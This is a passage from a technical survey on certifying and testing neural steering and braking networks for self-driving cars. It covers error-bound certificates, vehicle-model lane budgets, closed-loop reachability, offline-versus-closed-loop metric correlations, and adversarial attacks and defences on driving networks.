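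Fitting a bell curve reduces the number of altered copies needed for each image by extrapolating from a smaller sample. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre, and a sample of 1,000 copies typically reaches a little beyond three, so a test on those copies can't confirm that errors still follow the curve at six. Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact values on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. If that means one percentage point, the discrepancy could be ten million times the braking target.

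They also warn that random sampling may miss a narrow region of dangerous inputs and so certify an unsafe system, and that the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the tested range. The proposal is more convincing for modest failure rates, where developers can check the estimates by counting failures.

### Worst-case and statistical guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Probability | Main assumptions |
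|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer certificate | Every image in the perturbation set around a known frame | Certain, apart from rounding errors | Sound verifier |
| Smoothing certificate | Every image within the certified radius of a known frame | Stated confidence for each certificate | Random noise samples; the car steers with the smoothed output |
| Hoeffding bound on certified MAE | New frames, on average | 95% confidence in the example | Independent frames from the same conditions; known maximum error |
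| Conformal interval | A new frame | 95% in the example, averaged over frames and calibration sets | Exchangeable errors |
| No failures in *n* trials | New trials | 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* | Independent trials under the same conditions |
| gRoMA | Random changes to new images in one category | Stated confidence | Representative images; bell-shaped scores |

A developer can combine a worst-case certificate with conformal prediction by ranking certified errors instead of ordinary ones. For each of 999 calibration frames, the verifier computes an upper bound on the error that noise within 2/255 could cause, and the developer takes the 950th smallest bound as the limit. If the next frame is exchangeable with the calibration frames, then with 95% probability no permitted noise on that frame can push the error above this limit. GPUPoly could do the calculation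 in about 40 minutes. Loose bounds would make the limit larger than necessary, and a change in the weather could invalidate the 95% probability.

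## From a steering bound to staying in lane

A certified error bound limits the error in the steering angle, measured in degrees, but whether a car stays in its lane depends on how many metres it moves sideways. That distance depends on the car's speed, how long the error lasts and how the car responds. An error of 1° that is harmless in a car park can put a car over the line on a main road in under a second.

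### How far one degree moves a car

The kinematic bicycle model replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel that rolls without slipping sideways. Suppose the front wheel points Δδ radians away from where it should. At speed *v*, with wheelbase *L*, the car's heading drifts at a rate of *v*Δδ/*L*. The sideways speed is *v* times the heading error, so it grows steadily too, and the sideways offset grows with the square of time:

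$$y(t)=\frac{v^2t^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a 2.7 m wheelbase, an error of 1° (0.01745 radians) moves the car sideways by 400 × 0.01745 / 5.4, or about 1.3 m, in one second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it would reach the edge of the lane in 0.8 seconds.

| Speed | Duration | Offset from 1° at the road wheels | Offset from 1° at the steering wheel (15:1 ratio) |
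|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 1.29 m | 8.6 cm |
| 20 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.32 m | 2.2 cm |
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 0.32 m | 2.2 cm |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.08 m | 0.5 cm |

Halving either the speed or the duration cuts the offset to a quarter. If PRIMA's certified MAE of 17.05° refers to the steering wheel angle, an error of that size would move this car about 1.5 m sideways in one second at 20 m/s. If it refers to the angle of the tyres, the car would have to corner at more than 4 g, which ordinary tyres can't do. The model somewhat overstates the movement at higher speeds, because real tyres slip and most cars then turn less sharply than the geometry predicts.

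### Brief errors and lasting ones

A car can keep drifting after a steering error ends, because the error leaves it pointing in the wrong direction. After half a second of steering error at 20 m/s, the car in the table is only 0.32 m off its line, but it points 3.7° to one side. If the error then ends and nothing corrects the heading, the car drifts another 0.65 m in the next half second.

Steering errors that change sign largely cancel. If the error flips between 1° left and 1° right every twentieth of a second, the car moves about 6 cm sideways in a second, compared with 1.29 m if the error stays on one side. A certified output interval of ±1° bounds each frame separately, so it allows both cases without distinguishing between them.

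Feedback helps with both kinds of error, but not equally. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe a benchmark that makes a convenient example: an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its position from a camera image. With *p* the distance from the centreline in metres and θ the heading error in degrees, the steering angle in degrees is

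$$\varphi=-0.74\,p-0.44\,\theta.$$

The benchmark updates the steering once a second. If a single update is wrong by 1°, the aircraft moves about 15 cm off its line before the rule brings it back. If every update is wrong by 1° in the same direction, the aircraft settles 1.35 m from the centreline, where the correction cancels the error (0.74*p* = 1), and stays there as long as the bias lasts.

A gain larger than 0.74 would shrink this offset, though too large a gain makes a vehicle weave. The calculation also assumes that the network still responds to the offset as usual. Fog that hides the lane markings could both add a bias and weaken that response. If it halved the response, the same 1° bias would hold the aircraft 2.7 m off its line.

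### From lane width to a steering budget

Ghalan and colleagues, whose bounds over blended images came up earlier, turn this reasoning round to find the largest steering error a car can tolerate. Their simulated lane is 3.5 m wide and their simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 m wide including its mirrors, so a centred car has

$$\frac{3.5-2.164}{2}=0.668\text{ m}$$

on each side. Setting the offset *y*(*T*) equal to this margin and solving for the steering error gives

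$$\Delta\delta_{\max}=\frac{2L\times 0.668}{v^2T^2}.$$

The car has a wheelbase of 3.005 m and drives at 8.94 m/s (20 mph). With *T* = 1.85 seconds, the budget is 0.84° at the road wheels. At 20 m/s, the same formula gives only 0.17°, or 2.5° at the steering wheel with a 15:1 steering ratio. A tolerance that suits a city street is therefore about five times too large for a fast road.

*T* is the time for which a steering error persists before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted *T* on one road, using the steering bias at which simulated laps began to fail, rather than deriving it from the vehicle. They then used the same value for a second road. Their verdicts on the first road stay the same for values of *T* that differ by a factor of up to 1.7. Since *T* is squared, the corresponding budgets differ by a factor of nearly 3. But the agreement between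 the bound and the driving on that road is partly a result of the fitting.

The budget also assumes that the car starts in the centre of the lane. On the second road, the networks steered the car 0.40 to 0.42 m off centre in clear weather, which leaves about 0.26 m for any disturbance. Using 0.26 m in the formula would cut the budget from 0.84° to about a third of a degree.

### Bounding the steering shift around a lap

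The experiment took place in CARLA, on a highway and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. A conventional controller held the speed constant, and the network only steered, using images from one front camera. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear conditions only and another on a mixture of clear weather, fog, night and low sun. The networks learned by imitation with corrections. Whenever a network drifted off course, an expert controller supplied the right command, and that example was added to the next round of training.

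For each disturbance, the simulator rendered two images from exactly the same camera position, one clear and one fully degraded. The perturbation set contains every blend of the two,

$$x(s)=x_{\text{clear}}+s\,(x_{\text{degraded}}-x_{\text{clear}}),\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The team had first tried three other sources of disturbance. A physical fog formula reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, with an *R*² of 0.85, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the rendered ones. This is a reason for caution about any certificate built on a haze formula, since the network may steer differently on images that look similar. A public dataset of real adverse weather took its paired clear and degraded frames from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. CARLA's rain has a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

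The verifier then checked positions along the lap, one for every 1.6 seconds of driving, or 133 on the arterial road. At each position, it bounded how far the blend could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. The sustained bias is the average of these shifts over the lap. A network passes if no choice of blend strengths, which may differ between positions, can push this average beyond 0.84° in either direction.

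Ghalan and colleagues first tried using the worst single frame, then chose the average over frames. The worst-frame test was stricter, but it rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order.

Each network also drove three laps under each condition at full strength. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre, followed by the verifier's result. The distance limit was 0.67 m.

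| Condition | Highway, clear-trained | Highway, mixed-trained | Arterial, clear-trained | Arterial, mixed-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.28 m | 0.12 m | 0.42 m | 0.40 m |
| Fog | 0.40 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | left lane, not certified | 0.59 m, not certified |
| Night | left lane, not certified | 0.26 m, certified | left lane, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified |
| Low sun | left lane, not certified | 0.16 m, certified | left lane, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

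A certificate would be meaningless for the clear condition, because the shift is zero by definition. All five certified cases stayed in lane. Of the seven uncertified cases, five left the lane and two stayed in it. The most useful result is probably that the highway network trained in clear conditions was certified for fog and stayed in lane on its fog laps, even though its training included no fog.

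On the arterial road in low sun, the certified network used the entire 0.67 m, to the precision reported. A certificate that ignores the clear-weather error does not show this.

### Failures at intermediate strengths

No sound verifier, however tight its bounds, could have certified the two arterial networks that drove cleanly without a certificate. For both fog and night, Ghalan and colleagues found an assignment of strengths along the road that pushes the average about 20% over the budget. The laps passed because the simulator applies one strength to the whole road, and no single strength makes either network fail. Whether the missing certificate matters depends on the weather the safety argument has to cover. Real fog comes in patches, but to have this effect it would have to thicken and thin in exactly the pattern that always pushes the steering the same way.

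The paper takes its title from a different result, that the average bias can be larger at partial strength than at full strength. For the clear-trained arterial network, the average bias at full strength was 0.69 of the budget in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so a bound computed only for full strength would have passed both. But the bias was 1.01 times the budget at 41% fog and 1.87 times at 60% low sun. Testing only the rendered conditions would therefore have missed the largest average bias.

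Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the network left its lane in both conditions. But the failed laps ran at full strength, where the average bias was within the budget, so the peaks at intermediate strengths can't have caused the failures. The verifier's result was correct, but the network apparently failed for a different reason.

The averaging is a more likely cause. The budget comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers a whole lap, which on the arterial has 133 positions and takes about three and a half minutes. A 20° error at one position would take the car out of its lane, yet it adds only 0.15° to the average. Large errors to the left in one bend and to the right in another can cancel completely. Averaging over a few seconds would fit the derivation better, but it would need more closely spaced positions. The laps may also have failed because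 the views from a car that had drifted differed from the captured ones.

With ten strengths at each of 133 positions, finding the worst combination takes only 1,330 network evaluations, one for each blend. This is because the average is a sum over positions, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position. The paper points out that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive or to sample. That is true of driving, but the network can be tested one position at a time. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between those ten, as it did for Paterson and colleagues' haze thresholds.

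Nobody has yet tested driving under the intermediate conditions. The intermediate images are also blends rather than renders of milder weather, so an image halfway between daylight and night with headlights on may look quite different from dusk.

Results from one road did not carry over to the other. Sixteen further mixed-trained networks for the arterial road, in two sizes with eight random seeds each, drove 83 laps against a stricter limit, and none passed. Ghalan and colleagues rule out network size and image resolution as explanations and attribute the difference to the road. The arterial is straighter overall, but its tightest bends have a radius of 22–27 m, compared with 45–63 m on the highway. Two roads are too few to establish which feature matters, but either way the paper's advice is to treat them as separate operational design domains (ODDs), each needing its own evidence.

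They conclude that a bound of this kind can be part of a safety case but can't replace one, and that "certified" carries no regulatory meaning. They recommend it as a complement to simulation, partly because it can help testers choose which disturbance strengths to use in driving tests. An assessor needs access to the network's weights and, for this kind of disturbance, a simulator that can render matched pairs of images.

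### A cut-off without a vehicle model

An earlier tool took its tolerance from a judgement about danger instead of from lane width. Wu, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *SDLV*, adapted a verifier for image classifiers to a network with NVIDIA's steering architecture. Starting from one image, SDLV changes values inside a chosen layer step by step and maps the result back to a picture. It counts the steering decision as unchanged if three conditions hold:

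- The new output is close to the recorded angle, relative to the network's usual error.
- It is also within a fixed number of degrees of the recorded angle.
- The share of active units in the network, which the paper calls neuron coverage, is the same as before.

For their illustrations, Wu and colleagues set the parameters so that a change of more than 6° counts as unsafe, because beyond that "there is a high possibility that a traffic accident will occur". They give no speed or vehicle model. For the car in the first table, travelling at 20 m/s, a 6° change at the steering wheel moves the car about half a metre sideways in a second. The same formula gives nearly 8 m if the 6° change is at the road wheels.

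The neuron-coverage condition is harder to defend. In a sample of 3,000 images, coverage correlated only weakly with the steering angle (−0.25). An image that fails only this condition has a steering output within both angle limits, so it isn't a steering error. Searches with the two angle conditions found a supposed failure for 51% of images, and adding the coverage condition raised that only to 52%.

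The main comparison used 100 images. SDLV found failures for 37 of the images when it could alter up to 50 of the 1,824 values in the network's first hidden layer, and for 73 when it could alter up to 300. DeepTest, which applies blur, rain effects and similar transformations, found failures for 19. SDLV took 5 to 25 minutes to find each failure.

SDLV is presented as a verification tool, and the method it extends can prove safety if its steps are fine enough to cover the whole region. The experiments, though, stop after a set number of changed values, so "safe for 300 dimensional changes" means that the search found no unsafe change within that limit, which is close to a failed attack. SDLV also has no camera model or driving loop, since each search considers a single image. Wu, Zhang and colleagues later turned to a different technique in *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving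 Cars Using Convex Optimization*.

### Passing an interval to the controller

Another option is to give the certified interval to a controller that can handle every value in it. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) does this for road friction. Its network uses a view of the road ahead to predict cornering stiffness, which measures how much sideways force the tyres produce as they slip. The paper assumes values of 80,000–120,000 newtons per radian in sunshine and 20,000–40,000 in snow. Median smoothing turns the prediction into a certified interval.

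An adaptive controller then picks a speed and correction gains that keep the car stable for any stiffness in the range. Its vehicle model includes tyre slip, unlike the kinematic model above. More image noise widens the range and so slows the car, and in the limit the car stops.

This has a clear advantage over a fixed tolerance, because how serious an error is depends on its direction. A car that mistakes snow for sunshine drives too fast, while the opposite mistake only wastes time. In a version that classifies the weather, the certificate therefore allows any mistake on the cautious side.

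Attacks on the unprotected friction network raised an instability score from 0 to 200 on all three image collections tested, one from CARLA and two from real roads. With the smoothed network and the robust controller, the score stayed at 0 and the permitted speed fell by about 1%. The weather-classifying version did less well, with a best score under attack of 6.4 on the CARLA images, down from 200.

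A safety case would have to examine two conditions of the formal guarantee. The first is that the smoothed prediction on the unaltered image is within a known distance of the true stiffness. The second is that the stated range is computed from that unaltered image, which a car under attack doesn't have. A range computed from the attacked image can still contain the true value, but the allowances for attack and for ordinary error must then be added, whereas the published formula uses only the larger one.

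The image also affects only the friction estimate, while the controller receives the car's lane position and heading as known quantities. The method therefore doesn't need a model of what the camera sees as the car moves. A steering network does need one, because its errors move the car and so change the next image. The guarantee limits how far the car departs from ideal behaviour, but that limit is not compared with the width of a lane.

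### Following sets of states round the loop

Closed-loop reachability analysis extends the proof from steering angle to lane position. The calculation starts with a set of vehicle states, such as all offsets within 10 cm of the centre and all headings within 1°. A camera model turns these into a set of images. The verifier bounds the network's steering over those images, and a vehicle model uses the bounds to compute a set that contains every possible state a moment later. That set becomes the starting point for the next step. If no set touches the lane boundary within the chosen time, the car cannot leave the lane in that time from any of the starting states.

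Certificates around recorded frames aren't enough for the middle step, because this calculation needs a bound for every view the car could reach.

Slack in the bound at one step also carries into the next. Suppose a car halves its offset from the lane centre at every step. If it starts within 1 m of the centre, it is within a millimetre after ten steps. A verifier that treats the offset and the correction as unrelated has to allow for an offset of 1 m and a correction of 0.5 m in the wrong direction, so its bound on the next offset is 1.5 m. After ten steps its bound is 58 m. Keeping the correction as a function of the offset avoids this, but the correction depends on the offset through a camera and an image network, and each makes the relationship less exact.

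*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (2019) avoids images by using a small car with lidar. It calculates each laser reading from the positions of straight hallway walls, and combines this with a bicycle model and a network that steers at constant throttle. The follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), adds a learned model of faulty readings. To prove that the car gets through one right-hand turn from a starting interval 20 cm wide, the verifier had to cut that interval into 8,000 pieces, each 0.025 mm wide. If a piece took longer than a day, the verifier cut it again, down to a thousandth of a millimetre. With wider pieces, a laser beam might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

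### What stands in for the camera

No exact formula turns a car's position into a camera image, so every closed-loop proof about a camera-based system depends on a substitute. Estornell and colleagues build theirs by hand. They divide the scene into objects, rotate or shift each one separately, and layer them back together, with bounds on every pixel. This gives true outer bounds on the future states, provided the scene behaves like a set of flat cut-outs. That assumption is reasonable for the simple simulated tasks they tested, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but may not hold for a street with shadows and parked cars.

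Other researchers train a network to generate the image. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. A GAN also takes random numbers as input. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which range of them corresponds to real lighting or weather.

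*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so its network generates exactly one image for each state. The network is trained to reproduce the pixels that affect the controller and to make the controller act as it would on the real image. On four simulated tasks, including braking behind a stopped car in CARLA, the bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

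They also measured the sources of the excess width in the bounds. The image part of the loop caused 36–62% of it, depending on the task, for starting sets 1% as wide as the full range, and 83–96% for sets 10% as wide. The vehicle's equations were a smaller problem, which suggests that better camera models and tighter image bounds would help most. But when the braking task also allowed for uncertain brakes, more than half of the starting states were still undecided after the 800-second time limit.

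A model that draws one image per state leaves out changes in light and weather. It also fits one controller, so it may be less accurate after that controller is retrained. In the braking task, the simulated car's path differed from its path with the original camera frames by about 4% of the range of each state variable, and the certificate doesn't account for that difference.

### Emergency braking, cell by cell

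The strongest closed-loop result for a road vehicle's camera controller concerns braking. Akinwande and colleagues study a car approaching a stationary obstacle in the CARLA simulator. One network estimates the distance from a 32×32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divide starting distances of 0 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulate many starting states to look for a crash. If they find none, they try to prove safety by working forwards from the cell and then, if necessary, backwards from the collision.

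| Camera model | Verifier | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Earlier method | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Learned model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Working backwards settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells in the grey version, more than any other step. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the program had not yet reached, and the team estimates that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

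Most of the crashes are due to the car's limited braking rather than faults in the networks. At full braking the simulated car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. Given that limit, about 32% of the starting states lead to a collision whatever the controller does, and the program found crashes in 35% of the cells.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues designed a new camera model that takes the car's state and a few physical quantities describing conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. A certificate therefore covers an identifiable set of conditions. Because the conditions can change freely every twentieth of a second, the set includes flickering light that no real road would produce. Including it makes the proof harder, but the proof still holds for steady light.

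The one complete result uses the GAN, the less realistic camera model. Its grey images scored 0.45 for similarity to held-out simulator frames, and the new colour model's scored 0.82, where 1 means identical structure. The team also replaced the colour benchmark's distance estimator, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one that is easier to bound. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the program proved 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original, although the original's distance errors were less than half as large. All the images come from a simulator, and no proof connects any of these camera models to a physical camera.

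The nearest equivalent for steering is the taxiing-aircraft benchmark. Earlier researchers verified it with a GAN as the camera, but the images have only 8×16 pixels, and the runway extends 10 m to each side of the centreline, compared with 0.67 m of spare room in a traffic lane. Lane keeping on a winding road also needs at least three state variables, because the view depends on position along the road as well as on offset and heading. Dividing each of the three into 100 intervals would give a million cells. If each cell took as long to check as the average grey braking cell, the whole grid would take about 104,000 GPU-hours, or 12 years on a single GPU.

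## What driving experiments and road attacks show

Even without a closed-loop proof, engineers can let a network drive and check whether low error on recorded images correlates with good driving. Researchers have made this comparison since 2018, mostly in simulators, and have often found only a weak correlation.

### Steering error and completed trips

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in CARLA with different data, designs and training methods. They measured each network's error on recorded drives at several points during training. They then tested each version on 25 trips, with an expert program controlling the throttle and brake.

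In a town the networks had not trained in, those with lower error tended to complete a larger share of their trips. Ignoring the minus sign, the correlation between error and the share of completed trips was 0.39 for mean squared error and 0.61 for mean absolute error, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Each correlation covers only the half of the networks with the lower errors on that measure.

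Two networks had the same mean squared error in that town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed every time, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The steering record of the network that crashed shows a large, brief error in a bend, which hardly affects the average.

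Codevilla and colleagues' best replacement for MAE reduces every angle to left, straight or right and counts the disagreements with the expert. Its correlation was 0.65, barely better than MAE's. Weighting errors by speed or adding them up over successive frames didn't help, although the vehicle model in the previous section suggests both should. Perhaps this is because the expert slowed down for turns, so speed weighting reduced the influence of the frames where mistakes were most serious.

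Changing the test images raised the correlation more than changing the error formula did. For squared error, the correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when the recorded drives included artificial steering disturbances, and to 0.77 when they included images from cameras facing 30° left and right. These images are closer to what a car sees after it has gone off course.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues tested each of three public networks from Udacity's steering competition in 90 simulated scenarios with varied roads, traffic and weather. For every scenario, they calculated the network's MAE on images from a correctly driven run, then let the network steer and recorded its largest distance from the lane centre. The rank correlation between the two measures, which compares only their orderings, was below 0.5 for all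 three networks.

The team also set a pass mark for each test, 2.5° for the MAE and about 1 m for the distance. The combined counts for the three networks are:

| | Stayed within about 1 m | Strayed farther |
|---|---|---|
| MAE below 2.5° | 44 | 150 |
| MAE of 2.5° or more | 2 | 74 |

A low MAE did not reliably predict success in the simulator, since 150 of the 194 runs that passed the recorded-image test failed there. Runs with a high MAE almost always failed, but this is weaker evidence that MAE predicts failure than it seems, because 83% of all runs failed.

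The 2.5° pass mark may be too generous. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it from a car that strays 1 m in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which matches a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course. But a constant steering error makes the car follow a curve. With a 2.7 m wheelbase, an error of 2.5° at the road wheels moves the car about 4 m sideways in that time, while 2.5° at the steering wheel moves it only 27 cm if the steering ratio is 15:1. The team reports that a limit of 1.25° would change the counts but not the conclusion.

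Ul Haq and colleagues looked for road and weather conditions in which the two tests agree, so that engineers could skip the simulator in those conditions. The rules they found for predicting agreement were right at most 71% of the time. They do not propose a replacement for MAE.

### Scores for newer driving models

For newer models that output a planned path, the equivalent of steering error is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

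Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the CARLA comparison on longer routes with 82 variants of one design. They measured success by CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The left–straight–right measure from 2018 correlated with this score at only 0.22, and the best earlier metric reached 0.61.

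Their replacement gives more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty as the variance of the model's outputs over several runs with random units switched off. The weighted error reached a correlation of 0.69. This could be partly circular, because they also created some of the 82 variants by switching off units during driving, which might increase both the uncertainty and the number of crashes. But when they took the uncertainty from a single fixed model, the correlation was still 0.67 or 0.73, depending on the model. On a radio-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, the ordinary absolute error in steering and throttle tracked the driving score better than the weighted version did.

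*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name, which simulates a model's four-second plan from one recorded frame and scores it on collisions, progress and similar outcomes. This score tracked closed-loop results better than an earlier open-loop score did.

The second version of the benchmark adds pseudo-simulation, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model plans again from images rendered in advance from points up to 2 m to either side of where the human driver was four seconds later. Images from points near the end of the model's first plan count most. Across 83 planning programs, pseudo-simulation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for scores from a single plan and almost none for displacement error. These programs received the true positions of other road users and a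 detailed map, so the comparison doesn't cover mistakes in interpreting camera images.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for camera-based models. The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, was 0.90 across eight models. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the driving score across seven models, but the seven pairs of values it lists give −0.14. With so few models, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero.

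Wang and colleagues propose a simpler score that multiplies three parts of NAVSIM's, those for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Its correlation was also 0.90, but so was that of several other formulas, including the sum of the last two parts. Eight models are too few to choose between these formulas, because with a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

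A harder test came in November 2026. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, had models drive 269 turns at junctions in three photorealistic simulators built from recorded drives. Four of the released models they tested also have a score on the second version of NAVSIM:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
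| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The model with the lowest NAVSIM score passed the most turns in two of the three simulators. Its developers had reported results on AlpaSim, which may have helped it there, but none of the models was developed on Odyssey. On NAVSIM's recorded frames, the four models' plans for turns succeeded 86–95% of the time, under a stricter rule than in the simulators.

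This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.90. The eight models in that comparison include some weak older ones and span about ten points on the first version of NAVSIM, whereas these four lie within about three points on the second version. A score can separate weak models from strong ones but help little in choosing among the strong ones.

Gao and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for each type of manoeuvre alongside the overall score. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls for at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators of driving quality.

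### What a certified average inherits

With no noise and exact bounds, worst-case certified MAE equals ordinary MAE, so it can't predict driving any better. Allowing more noise adds information about how sensitive the network is, but not about where its errors occur or how long they last. If retraining lowered a network's certified MAE from 17° to 15°, the new bound would be as valid as the old one, but the reduction would be weak evidence that the network drives better.

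The studies above measured ordinary errors and scores, so their correlations don't transfer directly to certified ones. Certified intervals might predict driving performance better than MAE does. Aich and colleagues' results suggest that errors matter more on frames where the output is unstable, and interval width measures another kind of instability. Testing this would take fairly little compute. At the speeds reported earlier, GPUPoly could compute bounds on 99 frames for each of 45 full-size steering networks in about three hours, and the networks could then drive in a simulator.

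### A bound on every frame

A certificate bounds the error on each frame, which is stronger than a bound on the average. This would have helped with the network that crashed after a large error in a bend, because it would have exposed an error that the average did not show.

But Ul Haq and colleagues describe a scenario in which the network's error stayed below 1° on every recorded frame, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m from the lane centre when the network steered. They attribute this to small errors that accumulate. The vehicle model supports this. At 30 km/h, a constant 1° error at the road wheels moves a car 1.5 m sideways in about 2.6 seconds. A constant 1° error at the steering wheel would take about 10 seconds to do the same. A tighter tolerance would help with such errors.

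A tighter tolerance on recorded frames doesn't help if the network makes larger errors on the images it receives after the car has drifted. Gao and colleagues found evidence of such larger errors with the model called garage. Its planned position two seconds ahead was more than 1 m off the human path on 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions in junctions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

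They also tested how small changes in the car's position and heading affected its turns. When they rotated the car by 4° at the junction entrance, in the direction in which each model was vulnerable, three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they had passed without the rotation. Rotating the car in the opposite direction caused no failures. Moving it 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

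In the reverse experiment, the researchers rotated the plans from failed turns to correct the car's heading error. The typical correction was 0.7° in one simulator and 1.8° in another, and with it the car completed 36 of the 71 turns. With rotations of the same size in random directions, it completed three. These figures don't translate directly into a steering tolerance, because a planned heading isn't a steering angle, but they suggest that errors small enough to pass a loose limit can determine whether a car completes a turn.

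A bound on every frame is therefore most useful on the frames that the network's own driving produces. Artificially shifted views may be a poor substitute for them. When Gao and colleagues retrained a lane-keeping model, examples from its own driving accounted for 9 to 15 percentage points of its pass rate, depending on the simulator. After further training on situations where they had pushed the car off its line, the model recovered from such pushes in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without the new data. Its ordinary turns didn't improve.

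If the same holds for testing, engineers should record frames while the network drives in a simulator and certify its error bounds on those frames. They would have to record new frames after every retraining, because a changed network steers the car to different positions.

### Attacks and defences on driving networks

Attacks test the worst case more directly than ordinary driving does. Deng and colleagues tested five attacks. Four succeeded at least 98% of the time, and the fifth, a gradient method, succeeded 36% of the time. The gradient method was limited to five steps of 0.01 per pixel value, while another attack could change values by up to 0.3, or 77 brightness levels. The success rates therefore reflect the size of the permitted change as well as the quality of the attack. A change of 0.3 is about 38 times the 2/255 change covered by the pixel-noise certificates.

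Attackers who couldn't see inside the network had to train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and then try those images on the original. These attacks succeeded only 4% of the time on average. Deng and colleagues recommend keeping the network's details confidential, but this helps only until the details leak.

Deng and colleagues tried four defences, and none protected adequately against all five attacks:

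- Adversarial training reduced the success of only two attacks.
- Defensive distillation, which trains a second network partly on the first one's internal values, helped against the same two.
- Monitoring the graphics processor for unusual activity detected those two and, to some extent, a third. This can work only if the attacker's calculations run on the car's own computer.
- Feature squeezing compares the output for an image with the output for a simplified copy that has fewer colours or less detail. In one setting it detected more than 78% of the altered images from every attack, but its false-alarm rate was as high as 40%. At 30 frames a second, that could mean 12 false alarms every second.

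Zhong and colleagues trained a detector to recognise frames on which rain or fog is likely to disturb the steering output. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed frames and false alarms, reached 78.9% on steering networks. Such a detector could help engineers decide which frames to verify first, but it gives no guarantee for the frames it does not flag.

These experiments altered digital images, and the attacked or disturbed outputs didn't steer a car.

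### Changes to the road scene

An attacker without access to the camera data has to change what the camera sees, for example by altering a billboard, the road surface or a lane marking. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that use real stickers and tags. A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles. Two of Deng and colleagues' attacks partly meet this requirement, because each finds a single pattern that disturbs the steering on most images. However, those patterns could cover the whole picture, including the sky, and didn't have to work after being printed or from a different viewpoint.

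A physical change is usually much larger and more local than the changes a pixel-noise certificate covers. Suppose a painted patch covers 16×16 pixels of a DAVE-2 image and brightens the asphalt from 0.3 to 0.8. This changes 768 of the image's 39,600 values, or about 2%. An ℓ∞ set would need an ε of 0.5 to include the patch, 64 times as much as 2/255. The ℓ2 distance is 13.9, about 40 times the radius of 0.35 in the smoothing example, which is too small to allow even one value to change by 0.5.

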